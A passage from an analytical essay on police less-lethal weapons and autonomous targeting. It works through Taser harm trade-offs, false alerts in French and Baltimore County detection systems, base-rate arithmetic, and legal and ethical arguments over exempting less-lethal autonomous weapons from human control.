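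The weapon saves lives overall if more than one use in 300 replaces a shooting. The assumed risk is high for a Taser. At a risk of 1 in 4,000, near the top of the rough American range, one replaced shooting would offset 1,199 additional uses.

The answer changes once permanent injuries count, such as the loss of an eye to a rubber bullet. Suppose 30% of shootings and 1% of less-lethal uses leave a survivor permanently injured, and five permanent injuries are as bad as one death. A shooting then causes harm equivalent to 0.3 + 0.3/5 = 0.36 deaths, and a less-lethal use causes harm equivalent to 0.001 + 0.01/5 = 0.003 deaths. One replaced shooting offsets only 119 additional uses. If the less-lethal weapon permanently injured 5% of the people it was used on, the figure would be about 32.

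The table applies the same assumptions to 1,000 less-lethal uses. A minus sign means that the weapon reduces harm overall.

| Shootings replaced per 1,000 uses | Change in expected deaths | Change in total harm, including permanent injuries |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| 5 | −0.5 | +1.2 |
| 1 | +0.7 | +2.6 |
| 0 | +1.0 | +3.0 |

If the weapon replaces five shootings, it saves lives but still does more harm than good, because of the people it maims. If it replaces only one, it also kills more people than it saves. The table slightly overstates the net harm of less-lethal weapons, because it treats all the other cases as ones where police would have used no force. In some of those cases, police would have hit the person with a baton or fought them on the ground, and the injuries avoided should be subtracted from the weapon's harm.

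The calculation also shows that Tasers could have saved lives in Chicago without Ba and Grogger's study detecting it. After retraining, Taser incidents rose by about 0.51 per 100 officers a month. Under the first set of assumptions, preventing just 0.0017 shootings per 100 officers a month would offset the deaths those incidents caused. The standard error of Ba and Grogger's estimate for shootings was about eight times that.

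In England and Wales, 2,557 Taser discharges would have to replace about nine shootings a year to break even on deaths at the same assumed risk. Nine is more than double the number of times officers reported firing a gun. But the assumed risk is probably much too high for England and Wales. It implies about 26 deaths from the more than 26,000 Taser firings in the four years to March 2021. *The use of TASER devices in UK policing* describes only a small number of deaths since police began using Tasers in 2003.

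Even if less-lethal weapons prevent as much harm as they cause, that doesn't make each use acceptable. The people who avoid being shot are usually those whom police considered a deadly threat, while additional uses harm people who might have faced no force at all. Taser use also falls unevenly across the public. In England and Wales outside London, Black people appear in Taser reports at 4.1 times the rate of white people, relative to population. Because force must be necessary against each person, police can't justify an unnecessary shock by pointing to a shooting they avoided elsewhere.

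### What this predicts for machines

None of these studies involved a machine, but Ba and Grogger's model of officers' choices gives some idea of what might change. In it, an officer considers how long an option takes and the risks of getting hurt, hurting the suspect and being disciplined. A Taser can replace a gun because it is less likely to kill the suspect or end the officer's career. It can replace a fist fight because it is safer for the officer. In Chicago, officers were hurt in 16.5% of Taser incidents, compared with 53.6% of those involving strikes, impact weapons and other major force. But a Taser can also replace persuasion because talking takes longer, a possibility researchers call "lazy cop syndrome".

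An officer who sends in a drone from another building is in no personal danger. This removes a common reason for using force, since officers in England and Wales cited protecting themselves in 61% of their reports. A robot at a barricaded man's door also lets police wait more safely. They can keep talking to him for hours and may never need to shoot or shock him. If he is threatening a hostage, the hostage is still in danger, and a less-lethal machine is more likely to replace a gunshot.

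The same safety could also lead police to use force more often. They might send a drone to a minor disturbance that would not have justified risking an officer, and there would be no shooting for it to replace. Suppose that 1,000 less-lethal uses by officers replace five shootings, for a net saving of 0.5 expected deaths. If machines tripled the number of uses but still replaced only five shootings, the net result would be 1.5 additional expected deaths. They would have to replace ten shootings to avoid a net increase in deaths. If software also decided when to fire, the operator's time would no longer limit the number of uses.

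The model can't predict which effect would be larger, because that depends on rules as well as technology. Patrol officers in Chicago used Tasers about half as often after the retraining, which followed new training material on health risks and officers' personal liability for excessive force. A police department could similarly limit a drone to emergencies, but a threat of personal liability would have no effect on software.

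The London result is even harder to apply to drones. If the sight of a Taser provokes people, a drone hovering over a crowd might provoke them too, but one in a closed box on a school wall should not. The evidence on fist fights may be largely irrelevant, because a drone with only pepper gel can't take hold of someone's arm, as an officer who decides against a Taser still can.

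## What would change if a machine decided when to fire?

Software would have to work out from sensor data whether someone is dangerous, has heard a warning or has stopped resisting. It can probably keep to measurable limits, such as a minimum range or a maximum number of shocks, better than a person under stress. It is much less reliable at recognising threats, and where threats are rare, even a very accurate detector will flag mostly harmless people. Most of the technical safeguards for an autonomous weapon would also work on one that a human fires.

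### What a machine would have to sense

In *Hands up, Don’t Shoot!*, Asaro (2016) examined the ethics of designing police robots that use violent or lethal force, so his argument applies to Tasers as well as guns. He argued that the legal guidelines on police force require much subtler judgements than recognising raised hands, which software might learn to do. He urged robotics researchers to adopt a moratorium on designing such machines.

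The table takes the main safety conditions for human users and separates what sensors can measure from what is harder to establish.

| Condition | What sensors can measure | What is harder to establish |
|---|---|---|
| The threat is real | A gun-like shape, a raised arm, a person inside a boundary | What the person intends, and whether they are an attacker or a guard |
| The person had a warning and time to comply | Whether the loudspeaker worked, and the seconds since | Whether the person heard, understood and could obey |
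| The aim point and range are allowed | Distance, and the position of the head and legs | Where the head and legs will be when the round arrives |
| The person is not especially vulnerable | Approximate height and age, a wheelchair, a nearby ledge or pool | Early pregnancy, heart disease, drugs, mental illness |
| Bystanders are safe | How many people are close by | Who is a medic, a reporter or a hostage |
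| Force stops when the danger ends | Whether the person is moving or lying down | Whether they are surrendering, convulsing or unconscious |
| Injured people get medical care | That a shot hit someone, and where they are | How badly hurt they are |

Deciding whether force is necessary may be the hardest task for a machine. Under UN Human Rights guidance, officers should delay engaging someone if waiting makes force less likely and puts nobody at risk. Software could recognise a knife and still have no basis for predicting whether the man holding it would put it down after talking to his sister for five minutes. It would also need to account for options the machine lacks, such as closing a door or calling a negotiator.

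Someone who is deaf, is wearing headphones or speaks another language may keep walking after a warning, and a motion sensor would record the same movement from someone who understood the warning and refused to stop. A person on crutches may also take a minute to leave an area that others can leave in ten seconds.

UN Human Rights asks for special consideration for children, pregnant women, older people, people with disabilities or mental health problems, and people affected by drugs or alcohol. In 2024, a UN treaty body recommended that the British government prohibit using Tasers on vulnerable groups except in the most extreme circumstances, according to Human Rights Tracker's *ICCPR concluding observations 2024, paragraph 33*. Like a machine, a police officer can't see heart disease, but an officer can ask questions, listen to a relative or remember the person from an earlier call.

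Software might handle hazards in the surroundings better. The installer of a fixed Taser could mark a swimming pool or the top of a staircase as a place where the weapon must not fire. A drone would have to detect such hazards in flight, including any not on its map, such as a ledge or a puddle of petrol.

A machine could call an ambulance the moment it fired, perhaps sooner than a busy officer would. But someone whose heart has stopped needs chest compressions within minutes, and a drone can't give them. A remote-controlled weapon can't either, so there is reason to keep trained people nearby whether a person or a machine decides to fire.

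### How recognition software performed in France

France tested AI video surveillance at major public events in 2024, including the Paris Olympics. The software alerted staff to events such as a person entering a prohibited area, and the rules barred decisions about individuals based on the software alone. The official evaluation, *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images* (Comité d'évaluation, 2025), found that accuracy varied greatly by task. The first three rows of the table are Olympics data from the RATP, which runs the Paris metro.

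| Task | Alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Person in a prohibited area | 1,546 | 79% |
| Too many people in one place | 346 | 88% |
| Abandoned object | 193 | 22% |
| Person on the ground after a fall (Paris police and Cannes) | Not stated | None |

Intrusion detection is the task that matters most for an automatic barrier like the German tear-gas system. Of the RATP's 1,546 intrusion alerts, 1,222 were technically correct, but staff considered only 11 operationally relevant. This was partly because many security teams were already on site, and partly because people enter prohibited areas for harmless reasons and some, such as maintenance workers, are allowed to be there. A barrier that released gas at every alert would have done so about 140 times for each alert that staff considered relevant.

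Some of the errors came from relying on flat images. A person standing safely on a railway platform could appear to be on the track because their head and torso overlapped the rails in the image. A machine that made the same mistake near a drop could miscalculate someone's risk of falling.

The results for detecting people on the ground are the most worrying for a Taser, because a machine would need to recognise when someone had collapsed. The Paris police tried this function while setting up the system but did not use it in operations, because the software confused people with objects of similar size. In Cannes, the software mistook a kerb for a person.

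Only Cannes tested gun detection. During the film festival, the software produced false gun alerts when people stretched out an arm or scratched their nose, and it missed some guns carried by police officers. People who are surrendering may also stretch out an arm, so a weapon that relied on such software might fire at them. Across all tasks, there were 37,194 alarms during the festival. Staff dealt with 25,639 of them, and none required an officer to go to the scene.

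The system improved after the city switched to lower cameras and adjusted the settings. At the Christmas market, it detected soldiers' rifles, though it still confused guns with bag straps and pushchairs. It was right about the rifles, but the soldiers posed no threat, and better object recognition can't solve that problem by itself. Officers were sent to check only one detection, and the weapon was a blunt sword that someone had won at a funfair.

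The trial does not show the limits of current technology. The French Sénat noted that it covered only two products and excluded software that keeps learning in use. Newer vision models probably do better, particularly at distinguishing a person from a kerb. The trial also provides little evidence of how many events the software missed. Measuring that would have required people to watch the same video or stage incidents, and the users rarely did either.

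### The snack bag in Baltimore County

On October 20, 2025, Taki Allen was waiting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had been eating Doritos. Police officers arrived, pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and found only the empty bag, he told The Baltimore Banner.

A gun-detection system made by Omnilert had flagged him from a school camera. The Baltimore Banner later reported that the state's inspector general for education had concluded the software reacted to the position and angle of his hand, which held something that stuck out slightly past his fingers. In a lawsuit filed in November 2026, Allen and three other students say the software put the probability of a gun at 90% (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*).

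People corrected the error, but one person then repeated it. Omnilert's reviewers looked at the image and passed it to the school system at 7:04 p.m. Two school safety officials and a police representative cancelled the alert by 7:06, according to Baltimore County Public Schools (2025). At 7:17 the school's principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23. The inspector general found that a user who enlarged the image on a phone could easily overlook the cancellation message.

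If the camera had controlled a pepper-gel launcher that needed no approval, the gel could have hit Allen before anyone cancelled the alert. By 7:06, three people had looked at the picture and decided that nobody should do anything, which would have been the best outcome. A defender of the launcher could fairly criticize the police response by arguing that being sprayed is less dangerous than facing several armed officers who expect a gunman.

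According to the lawsuit, more than 99% of the county's alerts were false, but the inspector general's figures are more complicated. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects its software flagged. Of the alerts it forwarded over two years, fewer than 1% required the school system to notify police. If both figures cover the same alerts, fewer than 4 of every 10,000 initial flags led to a police notification. Matthews notes that some of the others involved replica guns or objects worth checking, so they were reasonable warnings for a human to review, but they would not have justified a machine firing.

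The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software does not consider race or gender. Allen is Black, and his grandfather still suspects that race played a part. Software that doesn't consider race could still make more mistakes with some groups than others, and investigators would have to compare false alerts across groups to find out. In France, software that looked for abandoned objects sometimes flagged people who were sitting still, particularly homeless people.

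Other schools have had false alarms like Kenwood's. Omnilert's system reportedly raised a false gun alert at the county's Parkville High School on November 7, 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Baltimore County Public Schools community*. In 2026, Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania switched off a different detector that kept mistaking everyday items for guns, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). The school had agreed to help train that system, so errors were to be expected.

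These systems also find real guns. Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, describes a district where one identified six. People make mistakes too. School police in Dallas blamed human error after a student walked through a school's metal detectors in April 2024 and later shot a classmate (Education Week, 2026).

Guns are hard to detect because they are tiny in the picture, vary in shape and are often partly hidden, according to *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Video* (2025). Rastogi proposes analysing the person's posture as well as the object in *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025). This could help when the gun is blurred, but posture also contributed to the false alarms in Cannes and Baltimore County.

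### Ten threats among 10,000 people

A detector with a low error rate can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose that 10 people in a crowd of 10,000 are threats, and a detector is right 99% of the time about both threats and harmless people. On average, it flags nearly all 10 threats, but it also flags 1% of the 9,990 harmless people, or about 100. A flagged person therefore has only about a 9% chance of being a threat.

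The share of threats in the crowd is called the base rate, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Real threats among 10,000 | Threats flagged | Harmless people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 100 | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 90 | 92% |

This is why laboratory results can mislead. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) reports that its weapon detector found 90.2% of weapons, and that 94.3% of its detections were correct. But only 444 of the 2,191 test images contained no weapon. The imaginary 99% detector would be right in more than 99% of its alerts on those 2,191 images, but in only 9% of its alerts in the crowd with 10 threats.

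Now suppose there is one gunman in a school the size of Deltona High, with 1,700 students. The detector would flag the gunman and about 17 students. If it searched only a hallway with the gunman and 19 students, a flagged person would have an 84% chance of being the gunman. Limiting where and when a machine can fire therefore reduces mistakes even if its software does not improve. Police officers make fewer mistakes for the same reason, because they usually go where someone has already reported trouble and point Tasers at only some of the people they pass.

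A machine on permanent patrol, by contrast, gets many chances to make a mistake. If it checked each of the 9,990 harmless people ten times and the errors were independent, it would flag about 955 of them at least once. Engineers can require several detections in a row before an alert, but a snack bag that looks like a gun in one frame will often look like one in the next.

A human check can remove many of the mistakes. If a reviewer correctly rejects 95% of the harmless people and wrongly rejects 5% of the threats, the 110 alerts lead to about 14 approved shots, 9 at threats and 5 at harmless people. This assumes the reviewer has time to look and isn't fooled by the same things as the software. The Omnilert reviewers who forwarded Allen's picture may have been fooled in that way, and the staff in Cannes could not keep up with the alarms.

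### Why a weaker weapon can make weak evidence seem sufficient

A programmer has to choose how likely it must be that a person is an attacker before the software fires. Suppose failing to stop an attacker does harm *M*, and using the weapon on a harmless person does harm *F*. If the probability that the person is an attacker is *p*, firing reduces expected harm when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as *p* being greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*).

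For a rifle, shooting a harmless person might be about as bad as failing to stop an attacker. *F* then equals *M*, and the software should fire only if it is more than 50% sure that the person is a threat. If a mistaken Taser shock is a hundredth as bad, the threshold falls to about 1%. Each of the 110 people flagged in the crowd of 10,000 has a 9% chance of being a threat, so a programmer who followed this rule would stop the rifle from firing at any of them but let the Taser shock them all.

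The calculation assumes that the shock works, although Tasers fail at least a fifth of the time. It also treats doing nothing as the only alternative, but moving the camera or sending an officer to look might prevent almost as much harm. And preventing ten attacks doesn't make it lawful to shock 100 people who posed no threat.

Tolerating more errors from the Taser system can also produce more total harm than the rifle would, because nobody would field the rifle at that error rate. If police used the Taser system at 1,000 events of this size, it would shock about 100,000 harmless people. At a death rate of 1 in 4,000, near the top of the rough American range, about 25 would die. At the rate of significant injury in Bozeman's field study, 1 in 400, about 250 would be significantly injured. These rates come from human users, and a machine's could be higher or lower.

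Police may also be slow to discover the mistakes. A wrongful death usually leads to an investigation, but the pain of pepper spray fades within an hour and the person sprayed may never complain. UN Human Rights says states should consider requiring police to document every use of less-lethal weapons, even when nobody is injured. For an autonomous weapon, those records would be the main way to find out how often it fired at the wrong person.

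### What a machine could do better

A machine doesn't get frightened or angry. A robot "has no right to self-defense", Asaro said in Stanford CIS's *A New York Lawmaker Wants to Ban Police Use of Armed Robots*. It can let someone come close or even hit it while police try to calm the person down. The law review article *Policing Police Robots* suggests that robots could reduce danger to officers and, if they made arrests and searches safer, injuries to suspects.

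Much of this benefit comes from moving the operator away from the scene, as a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva points out, so it does not require autonomy. But a remote operator can still get angry, lose patience or want to punish someone. Software would not shock a person for an insult unless it had learned to do so from training records in which officers did.

The other benefits are limits and records that engineers can build into any electronic weapon.

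| Possible benefit | Available if a human decides? |
|---|---|
| No fear for its own safety | Mostly, if the human is somewhere safe |
| No anger or wish to punish | Only partly |
| Blocks shots at the head or below the minimum range | Yes, software can block the human's shot |
| Caps the number or length of shocks | Yes |
| Records every use | Yes |
| Fires within a fraction of a second | No |

A launcher could measure the distance to a person, locate the head and legs in the image, and block shots aimed at the head or taken from too close. This would prevent some of the worst injuries from impact munitions, but it can't guarantee where a round lands. A round that travels at 80 metres a second takes almost 0.4 seconds to cover 30 metres, and someone who trips or ducks can lower their head by half a metre in that time. A drone directly overhead may have no safe shot, because the person's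 head and shoulders are closest to it and hide the legs.

Limits on the number of shocks are simpler. Two officers in Wilson, Oklahoma, shocked a man 53 times with their Tasers. If each Taser had stopped after three standard cycles, they could have shocked him at most six times. To limit the total to three, the Tasers would have had to share a count for each person, which would require identifying the same person from two angles. A fixed limit is also dangerous if someone is still trying to kill people after the third shock, so designers would have to decide who could override it.

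Tear gas needs a limit based on the space as well as the weapon. In a closed room of 50 cubic metres, 7 grams of CS is enough to reach the ten-minute limit in the American emergency guidelines. A launcher programmed with the room's volume could therefore be set not to fire a 10-gram canister into it. If someone could not get out for an hour, the corresponding limit would be about half a gram. The launcher would also need to count canisters fired by other machines and officers.

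Automatic records would help too. Tasers already store data on when and for how long they fire, and a camera-guided weapon could add video, distance and the software's confidence score. After an injury, UN Human Rights expects a report to explain why officers used force and what they did to avoid it. "Gun, 90%" would accurately record what the software calculated about Allen, but it would not explain why force was necessary. A human who approved the shot could at least be asked for that explanation.

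Speed is the clearest advantage that depends on letting the machine decide. ZeroEyes says a human check takes up to five seconds, and the officials' review in Baltimore County took up to two minutes. If someone is shooting in a hallway, even a five-second delay could get a person killed. At a perimeter fence or a sit-down protest, someone usually has time to look at the picture.

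## Is an exemption for less-lethal autonomous weapons defensible?

None of the arguments for leniency justifies exempting less-lethal autonomous weapons from the rules entirely. Dropping senior review is defensible for weapons that target equipment or wait for a human's order to fire. Letting a weapon be used without a human decision each time is defensible, if at all, only in rare emergencies such as a school shooting, and then the emergency is at least as much of the justification as the mildness of the weapon.

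The best case for an exemption has five premises:

1. Precautions should be stricter where a mistake would do more harm.
2. A mistake with a less-lethal weapon usually causes pain or an injury that heals, while a mistake with a gun often kills.
3. Waiting for a human decision can cost lives, for example in a shooting or a prison riot.
4. A machine doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold fire where a frightened officer would shoot, and it seldom needs to kill.
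5. If less-lethal machines face the same rules as lethal ones, police and soldiers may have only lethal options left.

The conclusion is that rules should require less human control over machines with less-lethal weapons. Each premise is at least partly true, but most support a narrower conclusion.

### Smaller mistakes and lighter rules

Police law already follows the first premise. Under the UN's 1990 principles on force and firearms, officers may fire a gun at someone only to counter a grave danger, such as an imminent threat of death or serious injury, but they may use milder force for lesser reasons. These thresholds govern when officers may use force, whereas an exemption changes who decides whether they are met. Amnesty International's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015) explains that force of any sort is lawful only when nothing milder is likely to work. Someone or something therefore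 still has to judge whether milder means would work before a machine uses pepper spray.

A defender of the exemption could reply that people accept automatic decisions, such as speed-camera fines, when little is at stake. But a court can cancel a mistaken fine and return the money, while the effects of a less-lethal weapon such as a Taser are "reversible" only in the sense that they usually wear off.

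The second premise also groups together very different weapons. Pepper gel rarely does lasting damage, while a rubber bullet that hits an eye usually blinds it. An exemption based on severity would therefore need a limit for each type of weapon. In his 2014 United Nations report, Heyns suggested standards for the accuracy and force of projectiles, the amount of electricity and the dose of irritant. He also suggested that a panel independent of commercial and police interests test the whole system in realistic conditions, such as in the dark. In an autonomous weapon, that system includes the software that picks the target.

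Such limits would be a much better basis for an exemption than the label "less-lethal". But officials could only know whether a machine stayed within them by testing it, so anyone who relies on the severity argument still has to require testing. They also have to count the machine's mistakes, because a programmer who treats each one as minor may let the machine fire on weaker evidence.

### When waiting costs lives

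The best reason to remove the human decision is to avoid delay, but a human check often adds less delay than it seems to. Suppose a drone needs 15 seconds to arrive, and a reviewer needs five seconds to confirm from a camera that someone is shooting. The reviewer can do this while the drone is in flight and finish ten seconds before it reaches anyone. The remaining delay comes when the drone rounds a corner and a pilot has to confirm that the person ahead is the gunman. That may take a second or two, but without this check the drone could spray a fleeing student.

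Saving those seconds helps only if the weapon works. EFF points out that in demonstrations, the school drones crash into stationary mannequins in controlled conditions. It also asks what would happen if a gunman shot at a drone and hit people fleeing behind it.

A prison riot is a weaker example. Suppose a prison installs dispensers that release tear gas when sensors detect a fight. If prisoners are beating a guard, seconds matter, but the gas would also reach the guard and everyone else on the wing. They may be unable to leave, and tear gas is most dangerous to people trapped with it in an enclosed space. If prisoners have seized and barricaded the wing, the standoff may last for hours, so a person has time to decide whether to release the gas.

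A rifle is more likely than pepper gel to stop a gunman, so someone who cared only about speed might prefer an autonomous rifle. Pepper gel has the better claim to an exemption because spraying the wrong person is much less serious than shooting them. The argument for an exemption therefore applies only when the weapon is mild and there is an immediate threat to life, which excludes most uses on crowds, at borders and along perimeter fences.

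### A machine that can afford to wait

The fourth premise comes from Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, who was writing about lethal robots in war. A soldier who can't tell whether someone is an enemy may shoot first because hesitating could be fatal. A robot has no life to protect, so it can wait until it is surer, and a commander can sacrifice it if necessary. In a version of this argument published by IEEE Spectrum, Arkin calls the approach a "first-do-no-harm" strategy.

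The philosopher Nathan Wood, in *The Problem with Killer Robots*, uses the same idea to distinguish lethal from non-lethal force. Wood grants, for the sake of argument, that robots will aim better than soldiers, think faster and avoid their worst behaviour. (In a 2006 US military survey that Wood cites, 7% of marines and 4% of soldiers who had served in Iraq admitted to harming non-combatants unnecessarily.) The argument then runs as follows:

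1. An army can defeat enemy soldiers by disabling them, without killing them.
2. The law of war forbids weapons that cause unnecessary suffering.
3. A robot that aims precisely and can take risks could usually disable a soldier without aiming to kill.
4. Designing it to kill would therefore cause unnecessary suffering.
5. If killing were ever necessary, the robot could ask a human for permission.

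Wood's robot would decide by itself whether to use non-lethal force but would need a human's approval to use lethal force. This is close to a less-lethal exemption, and a more careful defence of one than saying that Tasers rarely kill.

Wood's main example of non-lethal force is a bullet through the knee. Wood accepts that some people would die of such wounds. Heyns held that police should treat any use of a firearm against a person as lethal or potentially lethal. Wood also cites a proposal, written for the Red Cross, to count a weapon as causing unnecessary suffering if it kills more than 25% of its victims in the field or more than 5% of those in hospital. A weapon that killed 10% of its victims before they reached hospital could pass that test, but police could not accurately call it less-lethal.

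The argument also works better in war than in policing. Soldiers are already allowed to attack an enemy fighter, so Wood only has to ask how badly they may hurt him, whereas police first have to establish that they may hurt the person at all. Wood partly recognises this problem and suggests that robots should perhaps use only minimal force where most people are civilians. Robots there would need to understand what people were thinking, which Wood thinks they cannot do reliably.

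Arkin's premise also fits badly with the argument about delay, because the two rarely justify removing the human in the same situation. If only the machine is in danger, as at a fence at night, it can wait for a person to look at the picture. Waiting is too dangerous when other people are at risk, as in a school hallway, but then it makes little difference that the machine doesn't need to protect itself.

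Removing the risk to one's own side may also encourage more violence. At the CCW talks in 2016, Pablo Kalmanovitz of Colombia's Universidad de los Andes argued that forces facing less risk might go to war more readily and attack more often during it, according to Reaching Critical Will. Police with armed drones could likewise be tempted to use force more often.

Arkin has confined the argument to specialised missions, such as countering snipers, and does not use it to demand a general exemption. He has also supported a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons until someone shows that they are safe and effective, and a ban if they can't reduce harm to civilians. Heyns thought that officials should have to meet a higher standard when technology gives them better control over force. If an autonomous Taser can measure distance and limit shocks better than an officer, that is a reason to require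 it to do so and to check that it does.

### Would strict rules leave only guns?

Heyns agreed that less-lethal weapons can save lives and said police should use them where appropriate. A rule that takes them away can therefore do harm. This is a good argument against some bans, such as the California bill that Newsom vetoed, but not against requiring human control, because an officer who has to approve each shot still has the weapon.

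The argument for an exemption is stronger when a human can't stay in control. If a drone loses its radio link inside a concrete building, a strict rule would stop it from using its pepper gel, and officers might have to go in with guns. Amnesty International said it was unclear which policing needs only an autonomous weapon could meet, and a lost link is probably the best example. But police can prepare for a lost link with relay drones, a cable or a second operator nearby. The drone could also keep filming or block a doorway without using force.

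An exemption might encourage armies to choose milder weapons by making them quicker to approve. This seems plausible for jammers, which an army might use instead of gunfire to bring down a hostile drone over a town. For weapons aimed at people, quicker approval could lead to more force, since the evidence that police use less-lethal weapons in place of guns is inconclusive.

### Judging one person at one moment

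Opponents of an exemption argue that using force requires a judgment about a particular person at a particular moment. Police must try peaceful means before using any force, and then use no more than they need. A less-lethal weapon may keep force within that limit, but it doesn't satisfy the duty to try peaceful means first.

Judging whether someone is a threat is especially hard at protests. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) notes that peaceful demonstrators may push and shove, cover their faces, or carry gas masks and mock weapons to make a point. Someone who throws a punch may be defending himself against a counter-demonstrator. A robot's presence may also frighten people into acting strangely, and its software may mistake that behavior for a threat.

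In 2016, Heyns and Maina Kiai, then the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of assembly, concluded that officers at assemblies must "remain personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force". This wording covers all force, with no exemption for less-lethal weapons.

Some of these arguments depend on predictions about technology, and some of those predictions have held up better than others. In 2015, Amnesty International wrote that negotiation and persuasion were inherently human skills that no one could automate. Software can now hold a spoken conversation in many languages, so a robot at a barricaded man's door could at least try to talk him out. Testing would have to show whether it could do so as well as a trained negotiator, and opponents would be unwise to rest their case on the assumption that it never will.

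The ICRC argues that whoever activates an autonomous weapon in war must judge in advance whether every strike it might make will be lawful, because they won't choose the target later. This argument depends less on the limits of software. Suppose an officer leaves an autonomous Taser on at a border fence from six in the evening until morning. A smuggler, a lost child and a man running from a fire might all cross there that night. The officer can't make one decision at six that is right for all three, and using a Taser instead of a rifle doesn't solve this, because the child still shouldn't be shocked.

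Better software could weaken this argument too. If the machine could reliably distinguish the three, it would no longer apply one decision to all of them. Opponents would then need their arguments about responsibility and dignity to explain why a human should make the judgment even when software makes it equally well.

Force has to be necessary against each person, so showing that a machine reduces total harm wouldn't be enough to justify an exemption. In a passage on statistics about killings in his 2014 report, Heyns warned against a "crude utilitarian approach" that measures lives against one another. A legislator may still care about total harm when deciding which weapons to buy.

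### Pain without death

The law against ill-treatment is the clearest reason not to treat death as the dividing line. Nils Melzer, then the UN Special Rapporteur on torture, told the General Assembly in 2017 that any unnecessary or excessive police force is incompatible with the ban on cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, according to Scoop's *Arbitrary police violence can amount to torture* (2017). The ban also applies outside prisons, and a later UN text published by Atlas of Torture mentions protests, arrests and stop-and-search operations.

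International law allows no exceptions to this ban, even in an emergency. The separate right to security of the person protects people, in custody or not, from officials who injure them without justification. A mistaken Taser shock can therefore violate human rights even if the person is fine an hour later.

The European Court of Human Rights normally treats unnecessary force as ill-treatment only if it reaches a minimum level of severity, but that level can be low. In 2015 it found that Belgian police had degraded a 17-year-old by slapping him once in the face while he was under their control. Using a machine to spray a handcuffed prisoner with irritant would be comparable. A puff of irritant that briefly stung a trespasser's eyes might be unlawful without being degrading.

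Torture is a narrower category, since the main UN treaty requires severe pain inflicted intentionally for a purpose such as punishment. A sensor error would rarely qualify, but it could qualify as torture if a commander knew that a machine kept shocking people after they stopped resisting, and left it running to frighten others. Tasers raise this concern more than most weapons because software that misclassified convulsions as resistance could deliver repeated shocks.

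Pain inflicted by an autonomous weapon could count as ill-treatment because it was unnecessary, or because no human judged it necessary. On the first reading, a machine that shocks only people whom a careful officer would also have shocked is not objectionable in this respect, so the objection is about error rates. On the second, force is arbitrary whenever nobody has judged it necessary, so using the machine is wrong even when it makes the same decision the officer would. Melzer's word "arbitrary" could support the second reading, but the quoted remarks concerned human police officers. The first reading is on firmer legal ground, and it is enough to defeat the claim that less-lethal mistakes don't matter.

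### Who answers for a mistake?

When Heyns presented his report in 2014, he said that reducing officers' personal involvement raised the question of "who is responsible if things go wrong", Common Dreams (2014) reported. Amnesty International argues that a court can't punish a machine and that reprimanding software is pointless. It also argues that the programmer and the manufacturer can't foresee every situation in which the machine will fire, and that a senior officer can't prevent a particular shot without effective oversight. Human Rights Watch adds that operators may not understand why an AI system chose its target, which makes it harder to convict them of a crime.

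Wood thinks there are compelling replies to the accountability argument, and compensation is the easiest part to fix. A legislature could make the police department pay for every wrongful injury, even if no one was careless. It could also require the department to name one responsible officer each time it activates the weapon, which would give that officer a strong reason to ask how the machine behaves. But punishing the officer for a mistake nobody could have predicted would be unfair, and paying the victim doesn't explain why someone thought force was necessary.

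Human control doesn't guarantee accountability either. Amnesty International cites American drone strikes in Pakistan, which humans controlled, and says the United States failed to investigate the killings Amnesty had documented. It concludes that removing human control would make accountability worse. That may be right, but the example also shows that governments can avoid responsibility even when they know who carried out a strike.

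In practice, the problem could be worse for less-lethal weapons, because their mistakes can easily go unreported. The UN principles require a detailed report when police cause death, serious injury or other grave consequences, and burning eyes that last 40 minutes may not meet that test.

### Dignity, barriers and alarms

The dignity argument says that being hurt by a machine can wrong someone even if the machine makes no mistake. Human Rights Watch gives three reasons: machines can't understand the value of a life, they lack the compassion that makes people reluctant to kill, and they reduce their targets to data points. But it is writing almost entirely about killing, and the first two reasons are much weaker for a weapon like pepper gel. Failing to understand the value of a life is less obviously a grave fault in a machine whose weapon isn't meant to kill.

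Heyns applied the argument to less-lethal weapons too, writing that using unmanned systems, even less-lethal ones, against striking mine workers could easily seem "less than human treatment". He was a South African lawyer, writing two years after police shot dead 34 striking miners at Marikana. Almost all of those miners would surely have preferred a pepper-spray drone to rifle fire. But strikers could still object to an employer or state that answered their demands by sending a machine to drive them away.

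However, Heyns's example covers remote-controlled systems as well as autonomous ones. If the insult comes from facing a machine instead of a person, having a pilot approve each shot won't remove it. The example supports keeping armed drones away from labor strikes more than it supports a rule about whether a person or a machine fires them.

The complaint about data has the opposite problem of covering too much. A burglar alarm reduces a person to movement in a room, and a car-park barrier reduces a driver to an unpaid ticket, but neither insults anyone's dignity. Even inflicting pain automatically isn't always objectionable, since many farmers use electric fences that shock anyone who touches them. Few people would accept the dignity argument if it ruled out all these devices.

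A narrower version appears in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Human Rights Law*, a chapter of a Leiden University thesis. The chapter accepts that autonomous weapons might be able to comply with the law of war's rules on fighting, but holds that humans should still make decisions involving complex and often conflicting values. The table applies that test and a second one that seems relevant, whether a person can see and avoid the device.

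| Device | Can people see and avoid it? | Are there conflicting values to weigh? | Dignity objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar alarm | It does not touch them | Hardly any, and a person decides what to do next | None |
| Car-park barrier | Yes | Hardly any | None |
| Marked electric fence | Usually | Few, if the shock is mild and the fence is on a farm | Weak |
| Automatic tear-gas barrier | Only if they understand the warning | Often, since an intruder may be lost or fleeing danger | Moderate |
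| Autonomous Taser drone at a protest | No, because it picks them out | Yes, including safety, injury and the right to protest | Strong |

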